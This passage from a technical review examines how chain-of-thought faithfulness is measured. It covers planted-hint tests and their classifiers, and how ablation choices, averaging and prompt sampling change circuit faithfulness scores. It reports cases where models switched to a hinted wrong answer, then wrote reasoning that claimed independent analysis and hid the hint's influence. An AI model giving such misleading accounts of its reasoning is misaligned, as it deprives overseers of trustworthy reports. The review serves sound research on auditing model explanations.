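The results also depend on whether the edits worked. The paper checks this with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model. If an edit worked, the explanation that matches it should have the lower perplexity of the pair. This was true of nearly all pairs in fact checking but fewer than half in the analogy task, probably because the edits contradicted widely known facts, such as which city is a country's capital.

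When an edit fails, the explanation labelled faithful may be the less faithful of the pair. If only 40% of the pairs were labelled correctly, a metric that picked the more faithful explanation 90% of the time would score 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The analogy scores, including CC-SHAP's 0.32 and 0.94, are therefore hard to interpret. The near-chance scores on multi-step reasoning are stronger evidence against the metrics, because most of those edits seem to have worked.

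A second experiment edited Qwen's weights instead of its prompt. The paper reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the scores from prompt edits and weight edits, and concludes that the editing method matters little. But two of the eight scores are always close to zero, which raises the correlation. Without them, it is still about 0.89 for analogy but falls from 0.91 to −0.37 for fact checking and from 0.96 to 0.15 for object counting. On fact checking, filler tokens had the best score with prompt edits (0.82) and the worst of the remaining six with weight edits (0.46).

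### Deciding whether an explanation mentions a hint

Causal diagnosticity did not cover the planted-hint test, which many reports of unfaithful chains of thought rely on. This test needs a classifier to decide whether the chain acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 chains from 12 open-weight models, all from cases where the model had switched to the hinted wrong answer.

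The first classifier searches for fixed phrases and counted 74.4% of the chains as faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion study, lists patterns such as "professor" followed by "suggests". The second classifier adds a majority vote by three language models when no phrase matches, and it counted 82.6% as faithful. The third asks Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and it counted 69.7%. The phrase-search figure is uncertain because the paper's separate rates for the five types of hint average about 82%.

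The gap between the second and third classifiers depended heavily on the type of hint:

| Hint | Phrases plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor suggests the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| The question's metadata contain the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Improperly obtained information gives the answer | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
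| The grading system reveals the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the professor hints, the two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of chains. Given how often each one labels a chain faithful, they would agree on 53.7% by chance, so kappa is only 0.06.

Many disagreements involve chains that mention the professor's suggestion and then claim that a careful analysis led to the same answer. The phrase search counts these chains as faithful because they mention the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 often does not, because they don't give the hint as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to decide between them. But all of these models had changed their answers after seeing the hint, so their claims to have reached the answer independently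 are probably false. Claude Sonnet 4's verdict is therefore closer to measuring faithfulness, and the phrase search is closer to measuring whether a reader would learn that the hint was there.

The choice of classifier can also change which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the second classifier and seventh under the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings of the 12 models had a correlation of 0.67.

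Simpler keyword lists can produce both false negatives and false positives. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searches for words such as "professor", "consistent" and "source", and notes that this misses paraphrases. Words like "consistent" can also appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint.

### Changing the text or changing the weights

Even with a perfect classifier, the hint test checks only whether a chain of thought mentions one influence. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. They gave three small language models hinted questions, and the hint test classified at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful in every setting.

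They then applied two other metrics to those supposedly unfaithful chains. Filler tokens, a contextual metric, changes the text the model reads, and unlearning, a parametric metric, changes the model's weights. Filler tokens counted more than 20% of the chains as faithful in many settings, and up to 60% for Llama 3.2 3B. In every setting, unlearning counted as faithful at least half of that model's chains that it could test. Gemma 3 4B showed the reverse pattern, scoring higher on filler tokens and lower on unlearning.

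Another experiment gave each model the original question, without the hint, together with the chain it had written for the hinted version. Chains written with the professor hint raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three models, although they never mentioned the hint. The chains therefore helped to produce the answer, which is evidence against the view that they only justify an answer already chosen. However, an auditor reading them would still not learn that the professor's suggestion mattered.

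Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 chains. They take this as a sign that short explanations often leave the hint out for lack of space. But 16 chains would also give 89% if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. Users normally see one chain, so the rate for a single chain matters more to them.

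The language model that detected hint mentions was also unreliable. It agreed with Zaman and Srivastava's labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They therefore repeated the comparison on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions did not change.

### Training a model on one metric

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how metrics are related by training models to score well on one metric and then checking their scores on the others. Its framework, FaithMATE, samples several chains of thought per question, scores them with the chosen metric, and picks the best and the worst. It then either fine-tunes the model on the best chains or trains it to prefer the best to the worst.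 Sun, Wang and colleagues left out planted hints because of the classifier problem that Young found.

They used three models, two question-answering datasets, and six metrics: the four tests from Lanham and colleagues, unlearning, and CC-SHAP, which was too slow to train on. The table shows the number of cases in which training on one metric improved another.

| Training target | Metric checked | Dataset | Cases improved |
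|---|---|---|---|
| One of Lanham and colleagues' four tests | Another of the four | OpenBookQA (science) | 45 of 72 |
| One of Lanham and colleagues' four tests | Another of the four | LogiQA (logic) | 51 of 72 |
| One of Lanham and colleagues' four tests | Unlearning | Both | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | A contextual metric | OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | A contextual metric | LogiQA | 23 of 25 |

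If training had no effect on the other metrics, about 36 of 72 cases would improve by chance, so 45 is a modest result. The changes were also small, averaging 0.013 with fine-tuning and 0.020 with preference training, on metrics whose scores mostly run from −1 to 1.

Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target. However, training on filler tokens raised the unlearning score about 80% as much as training on unlearning directly.

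The added-mistakes and paraphrasing metrics conflicted most. Training on the added-mistakes metric lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. The added-mistakes score rises when a model changes its answer after mistakes are added to its chain of thought, while the paraphrasing score rises when the model keeps its answer after the chain is reworded. A model that becomes more sensitive to every change therefore improves on the first metric and gets worse on the second.

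Some of the gains reflect visible improvements in the text. Before training, one model chose "a spa trip" as a good way to improve health, although its chain of thought argued that spa trips might not improve health. After training, the chain cited the supplied fact that rest is good for health. The reasoning now agrees with the answer, but this does not show that the model reached its answer as the new chain describes. Sun and colleagues do not claim to have tested whether the metrics are valid.

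### Comparison with human labels

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tests metrics against human labels for about 1,300 chains of thought from four models. It evaluates each metric by its AUROC, the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen unfaithful chain as less faithful than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

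One metric removes each reasoning step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer. A large change should indicate a faithful chain, but the metric's AUROC was 0.349, so it tended to score unfaithful chains higher than faithful ones. Assuming that chains with wrong answers are unfaithful had an AUROC of 0.696, better than any of the metrics, because 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers.

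Separating right from wrong answers gave a clearer picture:

| Detector | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Language model as judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.830 | 0.679 |

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a reasoning step is removed, so the answer's probability barely changes. If the chain was written to justify an answer already chosen, it may be the only support for that answer, so removing a step changes the probability more. The same mechanism could explain why Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models usually scored as less faithful.

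The annotators who made the labels probably knew which answers were correct, which may have made them more willing to call a chain with a wrong answer unfaithful. They also could not observe the model's computation, which is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement of faithfulness. The language model judge read the same text as the annotators, so its high score may partly reflect similar standards for good reasoning.

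To avoid relying on the annotators, Angdembay and colleagues built a second test from hints. They gave a model hints towards the right answer on questions it had answered wrongly, and kept the chains that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with chains from questions the model had solved without help. Step removal again did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But the unaided chains all came from questions the model could already solve, where removing a step should matter least. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that this result supports their explanation of how the metric behaves more than it confirms the human labels.

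## How ablation choices change a circuit's faithfulness score

Angdembay and colleagues' annotators could read a chain of thought but could not see the computation behind it. Circuits are explanations of that computation, each one a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. Researchers test a circuit much as they test a rationale's sufficiency. They keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. Ablating means replacing internal activations during a run to remove the information they carry, so the score again depends on what replaces them.

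### The indirect object circuit

The best-studied circuit is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", the indirect object. Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies 26 of the 144 heads as the circuit. One group detects that a name has appeared twice, a second steers later heads away from the repeated name, and a third, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit also has two heads that make the correct name less likely and eight backups that take over when the name movers are missing.

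To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues used logits, the numbers a language model assigns to each possible next word before converting them to probabilities. The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Circuit faithfulness is the share of the full model's logit difference that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{C(x)_{\text{correct}} - C(x)_{\text{incorrect}}}{M(x)_{\text{correct}} - M(x)_{\text{incorrect}}} \times 100\%$$

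$M(x)$ is the full model's logits on prompt $x$, and $C(x)$ is its logits after the ablation. At a score of 0%, the circuit's logits favor neither name, and below 0% they favor the wrong one. Above 100%, they favor the correct name more strongly than the full model's logits do, which can happen because some of the ablated parts favor the wrong name.

GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, so Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

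Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over reference prompts that use three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These prompts have the same grammar but no correct answer, so the average keeps the grammar and loses the information about which name is repeated. They decided against using zeros because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average. They also found that zeros gave noisy results.

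"Interpretability in the Wild" used other tests besides the 87% faithfulness score. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct name, came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 in logit difference. But ablating the same groups of heads in both the model and this simpler circuit often hurt the model much less, because it still had its backup heads.

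### Six choices

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices researchers make when testing a circuit by ablation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | The circuit's parts can be whole layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, or learned features |
| Nodes or edges | Ablate a component's output for every later component (node), for one later component only (edge), or along one whole path from input to output |
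| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, a mean over reference prompts, or the activation from one other prompt (resampling) |
| Token positions | Ablate at every position in the text, or treat the circuit as specific heads at specific positions |
| Direction | Run the normal prompt and remove its information, or run an altered prompt and restore the normal activations |
| Circuit or complement | Change the circuit itself, or everything outside it |

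No two of seven earlier papers made the same combination of six ablation choices. For example, Wang and colleagues ablated nodes at specific positions by replacing their activations with means. ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by removing edges one at a time, uses resampled activations to ablate edges at all positions.

The last two choices combine into four tests. On the normal prompt, a researcher can ablate the circuit, which should destroy performance, or ablate everything else, which should preserve it. On an altered prompt, a researcher can insert normal activations into the circuit, which should restore performance, or into everything else, which should not restore it.

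Restoring the circuit and ablating everything else both test whether the circuit is enough, but restoring is more lenient towards a circuit with missing connections. When a researcher restores the circuit's heads, their output also reaches components outside the circuit, which may pass it on. Ablating every edge outside the circuit prevents this, because information from the normal prompt can then reach the output only through the circuit.

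### What happened to the 87%

Miller and colleagues kept Wang and colleagues' circuit and changed the test, using AutoCircuit, a software library they released with the paper.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using a mean | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
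| Ablate at every token position instead of those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more reference prompts to compute the mean | Higher |
| Test prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when the other name comes first |

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges at specific token positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the test that best matches their claim. Under that test, the median faithfulness score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that a score above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

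These experiments varied only three of the six choices, along with the prompts and the averaging. The effect of the number of reference prompts is the most troubling, because nobody chooses that number to reflect a view of the task. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template. The particular names in so few prompts probably still influence the mean, and a larger sample would reduce that influence.

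Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One completes the documentation of a Python function in a small attention-only model. When they ablated edges, its score depended strongly on the replacement value, and mean values gave much better results than resampled ones.

The other circuit recalls which sport an athlete plays. For a prompt about the football player Phil Simms, resampling takes activations from a prompt about someone in a different sport, such as Babe Ruth. Mean-ablating the whole model left accuracy at roughly the 33% expected from guessing among three sports, but resampling gave 0% because it inserted evidence for a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. A resampling score therefore depends on both how much the circuit retains and how well it withstands misleading information from the rest of the network. The researchers who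 found this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to describe the whole computation, so the 0% does not refute them.

### Two ways to average

The formula gives one percentage per prompt, and researchers want one number for the whole task. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided. Miller and colleagues also calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, which gave substantially higher scores. An example with two prompts shows how far apart the two methods can be:

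| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.05 | 295% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.05/2.05, or 100%, while the average of the ratios is 295%. The circuit is off by 0.4 on both prompts. These errors have opposite signs, so they cancel in the ratio of the averages. The average of the ratios exaggerates the error on prompt 2, where the model barely prefers either name and the circuit's 0.5 is divided by 0.1. Neither method gives the average size of the error, 0.4, which is about 20% of the model's average logit difference.

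Papers still use both methods. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, averages the per-prompt percentages and adds edges to a circuit until the average falls between 99% and 101%. A circuit that scored 0% on half the prompts and 200% on the other half would meet that target. It would also score 100% on the ratio of averages if the model's logit difference were the same on every prompt.

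*Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits that explain a single prompt, uses a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the size of the circuit's error to the gap between the model's performance on the normal prompt and on an altered one, with the ratio capped at 1. If the altered prompts gave a logit difference of zero, the two prompts above would score 0.9 and 0, for an average of 0.45. Overshooting no longer raises the score, but the score still depends heavily on prompts where the model's logit difference is near zero.

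Miller and colleagues found individual prompts on which the indirect object circuit's faithfulness score was tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. The most extreme scores are weaker evidence against the circuit than they look, because a tiny denominator can turn a small error into a huge percentage. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also considers this cause.

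### When the true circuit depends on the ablation

If only one test were right, a model with a known circuit would show which one. Miller and colleagues used two tiny transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a network's weights, so the algorithm the network runs is known.

One of the programs outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. In the compiled network, one edge runs directly from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The program uses this edge only to get the position of each character in the sequence.

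Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the replacement value, so the network has a different "true" circuit for each kind of ablation. Replacing the activation with zeros destroys the position information and the network fails, so the edge counts as necessary. Resampling inserts the activation from another input, which carries the same position information. The head receives what it did before, so the edge counts as unnecessary.

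This also changed the results for algorithms that search for circuits. An earlier study tested three of them, including ACDC, and found that none fully recovered the circuit defined by zero ablation. But all three search using resample ablation or an approximation of it. Miller and colleagues adapted the other two algorithms to work with edges, as ACDC does, and compared all three with the circuit defined by resample ablation. All three recovered it perfectly on both compiled networks. The apparent failure arose because the earlier study scored the algorithms against a circuit defined by a different ablation from the one they used to search.

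Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For the indirect object prompts, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that determines that the next word should be a name, and mean ablation to researchers who only want to know how the model picks the right name. Similarly, Yeh and colleagues proved that, for attributions, the best explanation depends on the perturbation.

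The argument works well for replacement values, where different scores can be correct answers to different questions, but it doesn't justify the other discrepancies. Miller and colleagues themselves say that a researcher who describes a circuit as edges should ablate edges, and one who specifies token positions should test them. The number of reference prompts and the order of averaging don't correspond to different tasks, so a score that changes with them is less trustworthy.

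A similar gap appears in trained networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a task with paired prompts that share a variable name. Resampling from the other prompt leaves the name unchanged, so the test doesn't measure the part of the network that copies it. Circuits reached good scores much more easily with resampling than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. For the indirect object circuit, resampling was the harder test, probably because the reference prompts contained three new names. How strict resampling is therefore depends on what the paired prompts have in common.

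### Rankings of circuits under different ablations

Later studies confirm that the choice of ablation can change how circuits rank as well as their scores. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored four circuits for the indirect object task under three replacement values. The third, optimal ablation, uses constants trained to make the ablated model's output match the full model's as closely as possible. The paper's score also subtracts the fully ablated model's logit difference from both the numerator and denominator, so 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

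| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning's circuits are the furthest from a score of 1 under mean ablation and the closest under resample ablation. Wang and colleagues' circuit is second closest under mean ablation and furthest under resample ablation. Part of this reversal may arise because Zhang and colleagues chose the sizes of the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits by their scores under resample ablation. Even so, a reader who saw only one column would draw the wrong conclusion about the other two.

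A circuit can also score close to 1 while missing most of the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of Zhang and colleagues' 100,000 test prompts. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 0.956 and agreed with the model on about 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but it made only 15.2% of the model's mistakes. Under resampling, its score was much lower, but it made 40.6% of the mistakes. However, its agreement on the other prompts fell to 91.2%, and a circuit that chooses the wrong name more often will match more mistakes by chance.

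Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts and added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit. On fresh prompts, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had scored well because mistakes are rare and hardly affect an average. Zhang and colleagues recommend stating the ablation rule and reporting agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

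Changing the replacement value can also make a circuit fail completely. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and uses resampling throughout. When the paper tested some of its circuits for the Python documentation task with means instead, the circuits from two models scored 0.00, while one from a third scored 0.92. These failures limit the claim to the resampled task, but do not show that the circuits were wrong about that task. Some researchers now routinely check a second value. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros and repeats its main experiments with means.

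### Nodes, edges and the circuit's complement

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much the choice between nodes and edges matters. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five language models of different sizes on a copying task, in which a model that sees "A B C D" and later "A B C" should continue with "D". They scored each circuit in two ways. The strict test kept only the edges that ACDC had selected. The lenient test kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, which is close to a node-level test. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under the lenient test.

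Here, keeping whole nodes gave circuits higher scores, whereas in Miller and colleagues' experiment ablating edges did. The different measures probably explain part of the difference. Accuracy measures only whether the model gets the answer right, and extra edges usually help with that. Logit difference also measures how strongly the model prefers the answer, and it can rise when a test removes edges that work against the correct name. Neither direction is a general rule, so a reader can't correct a node-level score by a fixed amount.

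The faithfulness score also depends on whether a test ablates the circuit or its complement. Wang and colleagues found that ablating all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. A test that ablates the circuit's parts could therefore make the name movers look unimportant, even though they contribute most to the logit difference in the intact model.

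*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the two tests using two methods of finding circuits. Matryoshka Attribution trains by ablating the complement. JuntaLearner, the paper's own method, trains by ablating the circuit and learns which sets of heads do the most damage when removed together. Across 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution beat JuntaLearner's default settings eight times when the test ablated the complement, and JuntaLearner won 12 times when the test ablated the circuit. Each method did better on the test that resembles its training, much as Occlusion did well on removal metrics that repeat its measurement.

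### The benchmark's two scores

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (*MIB*) was meant to make circuit-finding methods comparable despite all these choices. It includes four tasks, among them indirect objects and arithmetic, on which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) test methods using four language models. They give each prompt a fixed partner that supplies the replacement activations because, citing Miller and colleagues, they hold that the partner largely defines the task. For example, if the partner swaps one name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name.

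Fixing the partner prompts makes scores comparable, but it also favours methods that search with the same kind of ablation. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each edge from gradients, had an error of 0.03 with partner prompts, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since searching with partner prompts most closely resembles the evaluation. On a separate model trained to contain a known circuit, where the test compares edges directly and needs no ablation, mean ablation did slightly better than partner prompts, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 on a scale where 1 is best. This result comes from one small model, but it fits Miller and colleagues' finding that matching the ablations improves the score.

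Mueller and colleagues also argue that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want the components that help the model perform a task. Others want every component that affects the model's behaviour, including those that make it perform worse. The benchmark starts with the same fraction that Zhang and colleagues use:

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

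Here $m$ is the logit difference, $\mathcal{C}$ the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with everything ablated. Instead of scoring one circuit, the benchmark takes ten circuits from each method, with between 0.1% and 100% of the network's edges, and plots $f$ against size. It then computes two scores from the curve, where $k$ is the proportion of edges that the circuit $\mathcal{C}_k$ keeps:

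$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\big|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher values indicate that a method finds circuits that perform the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and values closer to 0 indicate that a method finds circuits that match the model.

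If one method's circuits score about 0.9 at almost every size and another's score about 1.4, the second method wins on CPR, 1.4 to 0.9, and the first wins on CMD, 0.1 to 0.4. Scores can be even further above 1 in practice. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical structure, reports a circuit that scored 0.20 on one type of sentence and another that scored 3.48 on a second type. By the logic of CPR, 3.48 is much the better result, but by the logic of CMD it is worse, because it is 2.48 away from the full model's score of 1 and 0.20 is only 0.80 away.

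CPR and CMD also rank real methods differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution on 12 of the benchmark's combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, but most of its lead came from circuits that outperformed the full model. They also summed 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations, and JuntaLearner got 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution 1.0, where a perfect match would give 12.

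*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) disputes that CMD measures how well a circuit matches the model. It argues that if a method correctly finds components that work against the right answer, it will include them in its circuits because their effects are large. This lowers the circuit's logit difference and gives a bad CMD. The objection is partly valid, since CMD is supposed to reward finding these components. The penalty should shrink as the circuit grows and includes the components that counterbalance them, so it applies mainly to small circuits.

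Small circuits have little influence on either score, however, because both give equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size. The range from 1% to 2% of the network counts as much as the range from 50% to 51%, where nearly every method has already recovered the behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a third summary, the circuit recognition score, which caps $f$ at 1 and averages it over circuit size on a logarithmic scale. They compare two curves for the same model and task, one that starts to recover the behaviour with the smallest circuits and one that stays at zero until about 1% of the network and then overshoots.

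| Summary (higher is better) | Recovers early | Recovers late, then overshoots |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The late curve scores better on both CPR and CMD, though by only 0.01 on CMD. The early curve has a clearly better circuit recognition score, and it is the better result for a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to study by hand.

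## How circuit scores vary with prompts and repeated runs

Even with the ablation and the order of averaging fixed, the result depends on the prompts. Algorithms that search for circuits measure how much each connection matters on a batch of prompts, so a new batch can produce a different circuit. Testing the same circuit on new prompts can also change its score.

### Circuits as estimates from a sample

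Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat finding a circuit as a statistical estimation problem. An edge's effect on one prompt is the change in the model's output when researchers replace the edge's activation with its activation from an altered prompt. Researchers want the average effect over all prompts in the task, but they can only average over the prompts they have. The algorithm keeps the edges with the largest averages and drops the rest, so a small shift in an average can change the circuit.

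Suppose an algorithm keeps the best two of three edges, and their effects on four prompts are:

| Prompt | Edge A | Edge B | Edge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.325 |

All four prompts together give the circuit {A, B}, and so do prompts 1 and 3 alone. Prompts 2 and 4 give {A, C}.

Researchers usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

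$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Here {A, B} and {A, C} share one edge out of three, so $J$ is 0.33. Two ten-edge circuits that share six edges score 6/14, or 0.43, and must share nine to score above 0.8. A difference in size also lowers the score, so a ten-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a twenty-edge one scores 0.5.

Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates effects from gradients, it was often larger than the mean. Even when the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to about 10% of the mean. The choice of prompts should therefore mostly affect edges near the cut-off, like B and C above.

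### How far the circuits spread

To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling prompts with replacement (bootstrapping), and reran the whole search on each. They used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", where the model has to complete a date range with a later year. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The table shows five of the eight combinations they tested.

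| Model and task | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8. Only the first row of the table reaches this threshold, and the three combinations left out of the table all fall below it.

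Overlap and error also vary separately. The greater-than circuits share few edges but have almost the same error every time. The agreement circuits in Llama overlap twice as much, but their outputs disagree with the model's on 80% of prompts. Both measures are needed to detect the instability of the greater-than circuits and the agreement circuits' poor match to the model.

Circuits varied less across newly generated or paraphrased prompts than across bootstrap resamples. On the five combinations that all three tests cover, the Jaccard index averaged 0.43 for bootstrapping, 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is fairly robust to changes of wording. But new prompts should vary at least as much as resampled old ones, so the tests may have differed in some other way, such as the size of the datasets. The error of Llama-3.2-1B's indirect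 object circuits was 0.66 with bootstrapping and 0.15 with new prompts, which also points to a difference in setup.

Changing the settings affected the circuits more than their scores. For the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared seven common configurations that differed in how they estimated effects, how they averaged them and what replaced the activations. On greater-than, six of the seven circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20. But one of those six had 10 edges and shared only 3 of them with the most typical circuit, which had 28 edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this low overlap, since the index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges. On the indirect object task, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations regardless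 of their overlap.

The instability is limited. Across 330 greater-than circuits found in GPT-2 small under many settings, the searches selected only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges in total, and seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, which could hide a core of edges that stays stable while the others change.

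Better estimates can also reduce the instability. Like Integrated Gradients, EAP-IG averages the gradient over small steps, moving from the altered prompt to the normal one, and multiplies the average by the total change in the edge's activation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces CEAP, which multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and stays there in the second, and the gradients are 1 and 3. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 2, while CEAP gives it 1 because the activation didn't change in the second step. On samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, with similar faithfulness.

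### Near-zero denominators

The same paper explains why faithfulness scores for single prompts can be enormous, as Miller and colleagues found. Let $Q_G$ be the change in the full model's preference for the right answer when the normal prompt replaces the altered one, and $Q_C$ the same change for the circuit. Unfaithfulness is

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_G}\right| = \frac{|Q_G - Q_C|}{|Q_G|}$$

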